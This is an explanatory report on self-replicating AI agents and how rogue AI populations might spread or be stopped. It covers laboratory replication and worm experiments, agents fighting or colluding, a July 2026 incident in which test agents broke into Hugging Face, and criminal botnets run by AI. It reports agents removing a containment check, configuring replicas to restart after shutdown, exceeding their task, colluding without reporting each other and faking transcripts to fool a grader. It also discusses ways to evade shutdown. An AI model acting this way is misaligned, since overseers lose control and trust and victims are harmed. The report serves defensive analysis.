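In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process on an easier problem. They told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the machine they were already using. Qwen2.5-72B produced a working, separate copy in nine of ten trials and Llama 3.1 70B in five. Neither model refused in any trial. Some of the failures were basic. In one, the agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down its own model, which ended the trial.

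Three months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave 32 models ten trials each. This time, a model had to get its copy running in a separate, isolated environment, for which the researchers supplied the login details. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of trials, and a Qwen model with only 14 billion parameters succeeded in 30%.

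The researchers also made the new environment harder to use by removing essential software, blocking network ports or leaving too little disk space. Qwen2.5-72B managed to copy itself under all three conditions, though the paper gives no success rates. It freed disk space by deleting existing files, which would probably be noticed on a real server.

Pan and colleagues say AI systems have already crossed the red line of self-replication. This is true by their definition, but the definition doesn't require breaking into a machine, which a worm has to do.

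### Breaking in as well as copying

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade Research, combined the two. They gave each agent the address of a website with one deliberate flaw. An agent that exploited the flaw could find a password for the server behind the website. The researchers tracked eight milestones:

1. Find the website.
2. Get the password.
3. Log in to the server.
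4. Get full administrator rights.
5. Find the model files on the original machine.
6. Get the weights onto the new machine.
7. Start the model there.
8. Get an answer from the new copy.

A run counted as a success only if the agent reached the last milestone. Some models often refused the task, so it matters whether refusals count as failures:

| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals as failures |
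|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. But the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The first copy would therefore be a Qwen model, and the outbreak would then spread at Qwen's rate, not at Claude's 81%. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate is more worrying, because that model copied itself and needs only one data-centre chip.

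The agents often found it easier to break in than to copy themselves. Claude Opus 4 got full control of the server in all 36 runs, but moved the weights across in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Qwen3.5-122B got full control in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but most of those runs failed after it handed over to a second agent that was supposed to do the copying. These failures usually happened because the agent ran out of room for text or a file transfer timed out. A better harness could probably fix much of this. But breaking in would be harder in practice, because the researchers had chosen simple flaws and real websites rarely store a server password where a visitor could reach it.

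A replica that refuses to copy itself slows an outbreak just as much as one that tries and fails. But someone who releases an AI worm can train an open-weight model not to refuse, so the higher success rates are the better guide there. Neither column is much evidence of whether an agent would spread on its own initiative, because the researchers told all of these models to spread.

### Do copies of copies still work?

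Air and colleagues then had replicas of Qwen3.5-122B attack new servers. Without refusals, the success rate fell from 19% for the original to 9% for its copies and 6% for copies of those copies.

Every copy has the same weights, so copying does not degrade the model. The later copies were better at breaking in, getting full control of the server in 94% and 96% of runs. The decline came after the break-in, when 30% of the runs that had full control produced a working replica in the first round, 9% in the second and 7% in the third. Each round used different target servers, and each replica ran on a setup that an earlier agent had improvised, so either might explain the fall. The numbers are also small, with nine, ten and six working replicas.

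In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented server in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, installed a copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and then the researchers stopped the experiment.

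Every server in the chain had a suitable GPU, and each contained a setting that pointed to the next target. At a success rate of 33% per hop, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. The run therefore shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often to expect one.

### How many attempts a replica needs

For a population to grow, the average replica has to leave more than one successor before someone removes it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a replica needs on average

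n = 1/p

attempts to leave one. At 6% that is about 17 attempts. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, 30 to 60 minutes, the times are:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts per successor | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 19% | 5 | 3 to 5 hours |
| 33% | 3 | 1.5 to 3 hours |

The 6% figure comes from six successes in 94 runs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 13%, or an average of one success in every 8 to 34 attempts.

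An average of one successor per replica is also not quite enough to sustain an outbreak, because a population that only just replaces itself eventually dies out by chance. A replica that makes 17 attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, has a 35% chance of leaving no successor. Even if every replica made 33 attempts, enough for two successors on average, an outbreak that started with one replica would die out about one time in five.

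Still, these success rates are high enough for rapid growth if there are enough targets. Suppose half of all replicas disappear every 10 days, as in the earlier growth model, so r is about 0.07 per day. At a 6% success rate, each replica then needs to make slightly more than one attempt a day to keep the population steady, and it has time for 24 to 48. The main difficulty would be finding that many vulnerable GPU servers.

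This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the replica, which was true in the laboratory. On a monitored network, every attempt might reveal the replica to defenders. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the replica removed with probability d, the replica makes about 1/d attempts and leaves about p/d successors. The population grows only if p is larger than d. At a 6% success rate, defenders would have to remove the attacking replica more often than once in 17 attempts to stop the growth.

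Shutting down a replica may be hard. A company can block an attack on its own server, but the replica runs on someone else's server, and the owner may not know about it or may not answer emails.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues tested a wider range of targets in June 2026. Their simulated company network had 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices. Each machine had at least one flaw that the worm had to find. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days.

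On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. In the longest chains, the last copy was seven generations from the original. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because its model needed hundreds of reasoning steps for each target. Slammer spread worldwide in minutes, so defenders would have much longer to react to the AI worm.

The worm identified the right flaw in 82% of its attempts and got full control in 44%. Most failed attacks used the right approach but contained a coding mistake. Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself successfully 88% of the time. That rate is much higher than most of Palisade's agents achieved, but the task was easier because the usual copy contained only the harness, not the model. The researchers had also written tools to do most of the installation because the model kept making errors.

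On the three machines whose flaws became public after the model's training ended, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, a single document with published instructions was enough. Many organisations take weeks to install a patch, so a worm that can use an advisory within hours of publication would have weeks to attack them.

Some replicas also solved problems that nobody had prepared them for. When a missing security certificate prevented one from downloading software, it worked out the cause and found another way. Others changed the worm's own code. The researchers had included a check to prevent anyone from accidentally running the worm outside the laboratory, but on some machines the check mistakenly stopped new copies from starting. Several times, the parent agent read the error message, found the check and removed it. In two runs, an agent set its replica to restart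 automatically if someone shut it down.

None of these changes endangered anyone, because the real containment was outside the machines the worm could control. They were also small repairs, much less extensive than the redesigns that Conficker's author released. But an AI worm evidently doesn't need instructions to edit itself when something blocks it.

Removing most copies of a worm may not be enough to stop it, and the best illustration of this was an accident. In one run, the researchers had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread rapidly. After 80 hours they tried to stop every agent by hand and missed one. That agent still had the passwords and shared them with its new copies, and the worm spread through the network again. The second outbreak could build on the first because the surviving agent had kept what the group had learned as well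 as the ability to copy itself. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their main results, and few real outbreaks would start with all the passwords.

### Is there really no single point of control?

Replicas of the worm on machines too weak to run its model sent their queries to hijacked GPU machines. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to install the model on each GPU machine it captured and to redirect queries if one of these machines was overloaded or unavailable. They conclude that there is "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation".

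The main experiment differed from this design because the researchers didn't have enough GPUs to put real ones in all 15 simulated networks. Every run instead used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks. Each replica sent its requests to the model through its parent, which passed them to its own parent, and so on back to the machine where the outbreak had started. Only that machine contacted the pool, so switching that machine off would have cut every replica off from the model.

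Only five of the 33 machines on the network represented GPU machines. If the worm captured 61.8% of these and got its model running on 68.8% of those it captured, as in the separate installation test, it would have its model running on about two machines on average, and on one or none in about three networks out of ten. This estimate is rough because it treats the machines as independent and ignores second attempts, but it suggests that on a network of this size the worm would often have a single point of control after all.

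The claim is more plausible for a worm that has spread across the internet. If it were running on GPU machines belonging to thousands of different owners, no single seizure would stop it.

Even then, scarce GPUs would limit the worm's speed. In the experiments, an A100 chip could handle about three questions at once and a newer card about six. Adding weak devices gives the worm more places to attack from but no more capacity to run its language model. In the growth model, b would therefore depend on the number of GPU machines rather than on N. All the new replicas in a run shared a fixed amount of computing power, which may partly explain why the worm grew roughly linearly at first rather than exponentially.

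Defenders should therefore target the GPU machines first. Cleaning one could leave many hijacked devices without answers until they find another, whereas cleaning a camera removes only that camera. Defenders might be able to find the GPU machines by tracing the questions that each camera has to keep sending.

The copies also shared a store of stolen passwords and a list of targets, which was meant to keep two copies from attacking the same machine. If defenders gained access to the list, they might be able to mark every machine as taken, much as defenders fed false peers to the Kelihos botnet. Robert Morris feared in 1988 that defenders would fool his worm in a similar way.

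### Would the copies act as one?

The machines in a botnet work together because they obey the same operator. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test from that August in which copies of the same AI model did not work together.

In each run, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. When its work kept disappearing, each copy soon assumed that somebody was sabotaging it and fought back. The copies locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own programs as someone else's.

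Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours per run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy forcing the others out or with no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to decide. In some of those runs, one copy had already locked the others out and then let them back in. In others, the copies agreed to hold a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original task.

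The conflict came from the instructions. Each of Palisade's replicas passed on the original prompt, so its descendants would all have had the same task and less cause for conflict. But replicas with identical prompts would still have conflicting goals if each were told to keep itself running and only one GPU was available.

Other experiments described on the same page suggest that copies with compatible goals can cooperate well. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise. When Anthropic had several agents compete to sell the same product, they kept prices high together even when they could not communicate privately.

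Copies also tend to make the same choices, which could hurt them. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for a piece of work. In another, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A rogue population could ruin its own machines in a similar way. Its members might also all fall for the same trap, so a method that catches one copy would have a good chance of catching the rest.

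Defenders probably shouldn't count on the copies fighting each other, though. More recent models mostly found a way to stop fighting. When a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no evidence that any of them tried to stop or report the others, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### What "adapting" means in these tests

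Researchers use the word for at least three abilities:

- Handling varied targets: working out a different way into each machine.
- Recovering from failure: noticing that something hasn't worked and trying something else.
- Outwitting a defender: finding a new approach when somebody has deliberately blocked the old one, and doing so again when they block the new one.

The Fudan tests mostly measured how well agents recovered from failure. The most capable models overcame about 90% of obstacles, such as wrong commands and missing software. Palisade's agents also had to recover from failures, and they faced four kinds of flaw. The Toronto worm had by far the most varied targets, and several replicas often had to try before one broke into a difficult machine.

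The researchers built some of this adaptation into the harness in advance, although no human directed the Toronto worm during the seven days. The worm's model tended to repeat failed attacks, so they wrote software that made it drop a plan after several failures and choose another.

None of these studies tested agents against a defender. Palisade's servers had no defensive layers, and Guan and colleagues installed neither antivirus software nor an active firewall, so the agents could keep trying against targets that did not change. A defender can patch the flaw between attempts, change the stolen password or disconnect the attacking machine.

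In the growth model, an agent would have to outwit defenders to keep its removal rate, r, low. The evidence that AI agents can spread is much stronger than the evidence that they can survive a determined effort to remove them.

### Tests against live defenders

Many standard tests of AI hacking also leave defenders out. The AI Security Institute runs simulated company networks in which an agent must complete a long series of attacks. In 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it planned to add security software and real-time responses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute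 Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on these networks. This lag matters for AI worms because a worm that carries its own model has to use one whose weights its author can get.

Some researchers have added defences to their tests. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), for example, describes a test on a live network set up like a company's, with security software on its machines. Such software follows its settings, whereas a human or AI defender can respond to what the attacker is doing.

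Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, put AI agents on both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to attack a simulated network and collect "flags", pieces of data that prove the attacker reached a particular machine. Other agents defended the network at the same time, in three different arrangements:

| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
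|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one important machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A defending agent that controlled every machine stopped the attack completely, for less than $7 in model costs. Protecting a single machine hardly helped on the larger network. On the smaller network, the attacker was blocked and went in through a second web server with the same flaw. This is a simple case of getting around a defender, but the defender had left the second server open and didn't respond when the attacker switched to it.

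The complete victories were mostly due to speed. On the small network, the controlling agent secured all six machines within three minutes, whereas without any defense the attacker had needed 29 minutes to take its first flag. On the large network, the defenders kept the attacker out by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. A real company would also have lost its website and email.

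The defenders also had the advantage of knowing the network's layout and administrator passwords, as a company's own staff would. In two more realistic exercises they also got a 30-minute head start. In one, the attacker took no machines, down from 16 without a defender. In the other, it took 45% fewer machines than without a defender and progressed about three times more slowly. When a smaller model defended the second network, it failed to change stolen passwords, locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

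Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model, so they have a commercial interest in AI defence. Their attacker also did not copy itself. A worm would have had more chances, because a copy on another network could attack again after the defenders had won on this one.

The results are encouraging for organisations that can give a defending agent control of all their machines. They are much less encouraging for homes, because nobody has administrator access to millions of people's television boxes. An AI worm there would be more like the attacker on the large network, which lost one route but could still choose from nine identical web servers.

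## Real incidents involving AI agents, and what ended them

The live defenders in the laboratory tests knew that an attack was coming, but the companies in the largest real incident so far had no warning. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI took nine days to realise that the agents were its own.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

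OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and an internal research model trained to be very persistent. The internal model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag to prove it had succeeded.

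Many of the tasks were impossible by accident. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI notes that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and three researchers spent six days at OpenAI to write the report. They found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents on a server they all downloaded software from. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Over 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

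No human told the agents to contact each other or attack anyone, but some agents directed others. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents also invented shared commands such as STOP and VETO, and some ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. This coordination often broke down, but METR believes the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

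The agents wanted to pass the test. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate their flags and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and broke in, mainly to find clues about how that grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader.

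Most agents joined as soon as the attack looked promising. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

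### Whose computers the agents used

The models ran on OpenAI's computers. The agents used 41 Hugging Face servers and a hijacked test environment at Modal, a cloud company, to run commands and move files. A small program on the Hugging Face servers checked a public page every five seconds for new commands. In effect, the agents operated a botnet of ordinary programs from a data centre, one of the possibilities that Amodei's warning leaves open.

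The group also grew without copying itself. OpenAI kept launching new agents for its tests, and those launched on 10 and 11 July quickly found the board and joined in. Because OpenAI supplied the new members, the incident provides almost no evidence about b, the rate in the growth model at which agents could replicate on machines they had to find themselves.

### How the break-in ended

The attack lost most of its participants at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. They included all 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. The agents had also found out little about the grader by then, so some might have stopped anyway.

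Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing who the attacker was or which AI model was involved. Its own AI tools had flagged the intrusion. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

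The agents reacted mildly to being locked out. One decided that the service must be overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another posted a notice that a stolen credential no longer worked.

Agents remained active inside OpenAI, however. On 19 July, some that were running a different internal model found keys and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the software server. Similarly, in the Toronto experiment, one surviving worm still had the passwords and restarted the outbreak. The later agents at OpenAI didn't need a survivor, because the keys and code were still on the server.

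An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the test. Early on 20 July its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, but found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Did OpenAI have an off-switch?

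OpenAI could stop every agent because it controlled the computers they ran on. If agents were running on stolen machines, no single owner could stop them all.

But Hugging Face removed the attackers without this off-switch or any help from OpenAI. Its defences could also have worked against agents running on hijacked computers, though they would have protected only Hugging Face, and the agents could have attacked someone else.

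Shutting down the agents was slow even though they had a single owner. OpenAI knew by 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and needed another nine days to find and stop the last version of the model. A population of escaped agents would be much harder to count. But OpenAI was searching for every version of a model family, including versions that had done little, and a defender trying only to stop an attack might not need to be so thorough.

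OpenAI has since tried to respond faster. Willison (2026) quotes a report from Australia's parliament in which the company's chief strategy officer described new monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if models misuse the internet.

### Two months of missed warnings

Agents had been leaving each other messages on OpenAI's software server since 12 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were doing this, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents then sent the server so many requests that it crashed on 4 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator access, investigators took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 6 July OpenAI had replaced the server with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages.

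This resembled a botnet takedown, and its effect lasted about as long as that of the early Kelihos takedowns. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board, though no operator had told them to. They built it differently, partly because the old method was no longer available.

OpenAI notes that it trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so this habit could remain in the model's weights after OpenAI deleted every message. Criminals rebuild a botnet because they remember how and still want the money, whereas these agents may have just repeated what had worked in training.

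After Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the incident to its own agents on 20 July, when the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had taken about two days to detect and expel the agents. OpenAI probably found them harder to notice because it had asked them to hack, so an alert about hacking looked like part of the test.

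METR found that many of the agents aimed to falsify their transcripts, but in the cases it saw, they aimed to fool the automatic grader rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all of which appeared to be small trials. METR had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of this material. It noticed no lies from them but couldn't rule them out.

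More activity kept coming to light. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and that outside researchers had found activity before and after the period they first described. In October, Willison traced edits to public wikis, apparently by AI agents, back to 11 May.

### The criminal whose AI ran a botnet

A second case had an obvious operator. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. TrendAI obtained 200 logs of his conversations with Gemini CLI, a Google tool that lets an AI model run commands on a computer. The logs cover about a month from 19 March 2026.

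The criminal typed requests in Russian, asking, for example, which machines were online or what files were on the doctor's computer. The AI did all the programming, ran all the commands and solved about 90% of the technical problems. It also made unprompted suggestions, including 59 in one session. The criminal wrote only 11% of the text in the logs, but he chose the victims and decided what to do next.

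When firewalls and antivirus software began blocking the botnet's connections, he decided to move it to a new command server. He told the AI to study a set of instructions it had helped write. Six minutes later the new server was running. The AI had fixed several errors on its own, including one that made a web security service block its requests.

The botnet took much longer to recover. When the criminal returned from a break, none of the eight infected computers had connected to the new server. The AI eventually worked out that some of their traffic was still going to the old server and told him to shut it down. All eight were back two hours and 40 minutes after he had first asked for the move. That is still fast, but the delay matters because a command server is useless until bots connect to it.

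This was also a planned move rather than a recovery from a police raid. The criminal still had his accounts and bots, and the old server was running. If police had taken over the address the bots contacted, a new server would not have been enough. He would have needed another way to reach the clinic's computers, or new victims.

TrendAI is more worried about how easily others could copy the operation. The operation's three instruction files fit on four printed pages, and a criminal could share them on a forum. Someone with little technical skill could then have an AI agent use them to set up a similar botnet. TrendAI still considers takedowns effective, but expects them to achieve less when attackers can rebuild so quickly.

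The AI did refuse when the criminal asked it to build a program that would search a network and infect as many machines as possible. It told him this crossed a line, and he moved on to something else. Google could also have cut off his access to Gemini, although he might have switched to another model. TrendAI reports no arrest or takedown, so it is unclear what ended this botnet, if anything did.

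### Agents that think with stolen AI models

Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, at the security company Symantec, describe an AI agent that criminals operated as a tool. It searched for AI models that their owners had left open to the internet and used them to plan its attacks, so the owners paid for the computing. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a more dramatic account of this research, in which an agent recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

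In the summer of 2026, hackers sent their full instructions to a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected model, according to Markovic (2026) in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. They told the model to find new targets, steal data and install mining software for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, a mode they called "Skynet". They also supplied about 74 tools, including some for controlling a botnet.

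It is unknown how much of this the agent ever did unaided. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether it worked. A limit of 100,000 steps doesn't mean that any agent completed that many useful ones, and the models in the Toronto and Palisade experiments often failed after far fewer.

There is better evidence that criminals are using hijacked models for hacking in general. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs used decoys to catch three operators doing this. The security company Sysdig observed another in June. In May, Sysdig had also watched a different attacker's agent get from one known flaw to an internal database in four moves, though Sysdig couldn't see where that agent's model was running.

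An agent that uses a model on someone else's server doesn't need its own hardware to run one, but this lasts only until the owner notices. The operators can then look for another server, and there were about 175,000 exposed model servers in January 2026. Defenders might achieve more by getting owners to secure these servers than by tracing the operators, who send their requests through other people's systems.

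### How the endings compare with botnet takedowns

Kelihos is a useful comparison because its history included failed takedowns as well as an arrest.

| Case | Who was in charge | Where the AI ran | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | No human; some agents directed others | OpenAI's computers | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons, Hugging Face expelled the rest, and OpenAI shut down the models |
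| Dental clinic botnet, 2026 | One criminal | Google's service | No known ending |
| Agent using exposed models, 2026 | Unknown criminals | Other people's model servers | No known ending |
| Kelihos, 2010–2017 | Peter Levashov | No AI | Arrest and takeover of the network |

A criminal who left the technical work to an AI still rebuilt his command server in minutes, but experienced criminals could already rebuild quickly. The third version of Kelihos was running 20 minutes after defenders took down the second. Emotet's crew, which had lost its bots, needed about ten months and another botnet's infected machines to return. AI seems to help most with the part of rebuilding that was already fast for experts. It would make a bigger difference if it could also replace lost bots quickly, but the dental clinic case doesn't show whether it can, because the criminal never lost his bots.

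Some criminals are also trying to operate without a server that police could seize. In July 2026, the security company CloudSEK found an operator who was using AI agents and developing a system to hide commands on a public blockchain. This would make a takedown harder, because no single hosting company can take down a blockchain, but police can still arrest an operator who relies on one.

The OpenAI incident has no good equivalent in botnet history, because hundreds of agents started working together without anyone planning it and kept finding new ways to communicate. The computers that ran the models were a more important chokepoint than the server that carried almost all the agents' known messages. The agents had a replacement message board two days after OpenAI wiped the first.

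Cutting off money would not have stopped these agents, because they were not trying to earn any. But their motive might have offered another way to stop them. If OpenAI had told them that nobody would check how they got their flags, most would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. They would have cheated on the test instead, which is a much smaller problem. This approach would only work on agents that want something harmless enough for defenders to give them.

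### Has an AI population ever sustained itself outside human control?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of a population of rogue AI agents as Crawley and Tanaka define it, because their definition requires members to help add more. OpenAI calls its own incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, but those agents depended on OpenAI for their computers and for new members, so they do not meet the definition.

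The other incidents fall short for different reasons. The dental clinic botnet needed its criminal to make decisions, and its AI refused to build anything that spread by itself. The agent that used exposed models comes closer in design, because its operators wanted it to keep finding victims on its own. But it was supposed to leave mining software on the machines it infected, and Symantec did not observe it copying itself. The Alibaba-linked team's experimental agent mined cryptocurrency without permission, but it used GPUs set aside for its training, according to BeInCrypto.

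The lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against a large population of replicas than against a small one. A few replicas on neglected servers could go unnoticed for months, as cryptocurrency miners have. A population that doubled every few days would soon attack so many machines that some would probably be decoys. Researchers would still have to recognise those attacks among other traffic. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and most were routine searches for exposed models or attempts to use stolen keys.

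## What security experts and AI researchers conclude, and why they disagree

Without a confirmed case to study, experts can only predict how hard a population of rogue AI agents would be to stop. They disagree partly because they imagine different agents running on different computers.

### METR's hidden clusters

The first full statement of the case for worry came from METR in November 2024. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes describe a scenario with roughly four steps:

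1. A capable model ends up outside anyone's control, for example after a theft or an open release.
2. Agents running the model make money and spend it on computing power, which lets them run more agents.
3. They evade attempts to shut them down.
4. The population grows large enough to do serious damage.

For the third step, Clymer and colleagues imagine many small, hidden clusters of computers, and think the authorities could not practically track down most of them. Unlike a hijacked computer, a back office full of chips that the agents paid for has no outside owner who may notice something wrong.

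The three disagreed about whether fairly weak agents would ever control more computing power than 10,000 H100s. Renting that many for a year would cost $88 million to $175 million, at $1 to $2 an hour per chip, and agents might be able to raise that much through fraud. In 2024 the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion of losses to business email compromise, in which someone poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a payment. Taking 5% of that would bring in $140 million. But agents responsible for 5% of a major type of fraud would attract a lot of police attention, and they would have to launder the money before spending it.

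Finding the hardware also seems possible, since 10,000 H100s provide less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power. Hijacked household devices couldn't supply that much, because the agents would need about 250 botnets the size of Kimwolf.

A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would fill four servers with eight H100s each. The 10,000 chips could therefore form about 310 clusters, each using roughly as much electricity as 30 American homes. If police found 280 of the clusters, the other 30 could rebuild as long as they were still earning money.

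This scenario is vulnerable because it needs people to sign the lease, take delivery of the servers and replace broken parts. The agents could hire people who don't know who they are working for, but police can arrest or question those people, and each of them might lead to a cluster. A population of agents that buys its own hardware therefore has some of the weaknesses of a botnet with a human operator.

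Since 2024, agents have copied themselves between servers in laboratories, and hundreds of them have worked together in a real attack. That makes the rogue-agent scenario more plausible, but most of the new evidence is about breaking into computers and copying themselves, the abilities agents need least if they buy their computers. Nobody has shown agents paying to rent their own computers for months or hiding a cluster from a serious investigation.

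### Could cloud companies refuse to serve them?

Stopping rogue agents from buying computing power may be easier than stopping them from making money. Online fraud has millions of potential victims, whereas powerful chips are expensive and relatively few companies rent them out. The more agents there are, the more computing power they need and the easier they should be to spot.

At present, some small cloud companies barely check who their customers are. An agent could also set up a fake start-up, or recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops.

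A large model does not need to run in one place. If a model were split across several servers, each passing on 32 kilobytes per token, a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens per second, so the connection need not be the bottleneck. An agent could rent each server from a different company, and each company would see one customer renting one ordinary server.

Cancelling a cloud account achieves much less than cancelling a spammer's merchant account did, because a new cloud account takes only minutes to set up. Identity checks at every cloud company would make accounts harder to replace, and would probably keep a rogue AI population from getting more than a small share of the world's chips, but they would be less likely to eliminate that population. Even governments that agreed to slow AI development would find eliminating it harder than policing a few huge training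 projects, because they would have to find thousands of small customers.

### Amodei's forecast

Amodei gave a similar warning in September 2026. He said that within 6 to 12 months, a period ending between March and September 2027, a swarm as misaligned as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not predict that such a swarm would appear.

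Estimates that extend past trends give later dates. METR has estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and the AI Security Institute has estimated eight months for hacking tasks. A month is a reasonable guess at how long an agent would have to keep up a campaign against well-defended networks without help. If models can now do tasks that take a skilled person a working day, they need between four and five more doublings to reach a working month. At these rates, they would get there in the second half of 2029, or in mid-2028 if the doubling time were four months.

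Amodei argues that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026 because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. He could also answer that a swarm may not need any agent that can work for a month if each agent does a day's work and leaves good notes for the next. OpenAI's agents did something like this for several days, but their work often broke down, and OpenAI was paying for their computers.

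The first agents able to run such a campaign will probably have human operators, since governments and criminals have good reasons to build them. An operator could then lose control of an agent, much as NotPetya, destructive malware released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. An escaped agent would have to find its own computers and money, resist efforts to shut it down, and keep to some goal throughout. Early versions would probably fail at one of these tasks.

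The damage figure is hard to check. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls a security company's faulty update, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Even $200 billion would be 37 times as much. However, the company that caused the outage wanted to end it and published a fix within hours, whereas a swarm might keep attacking.

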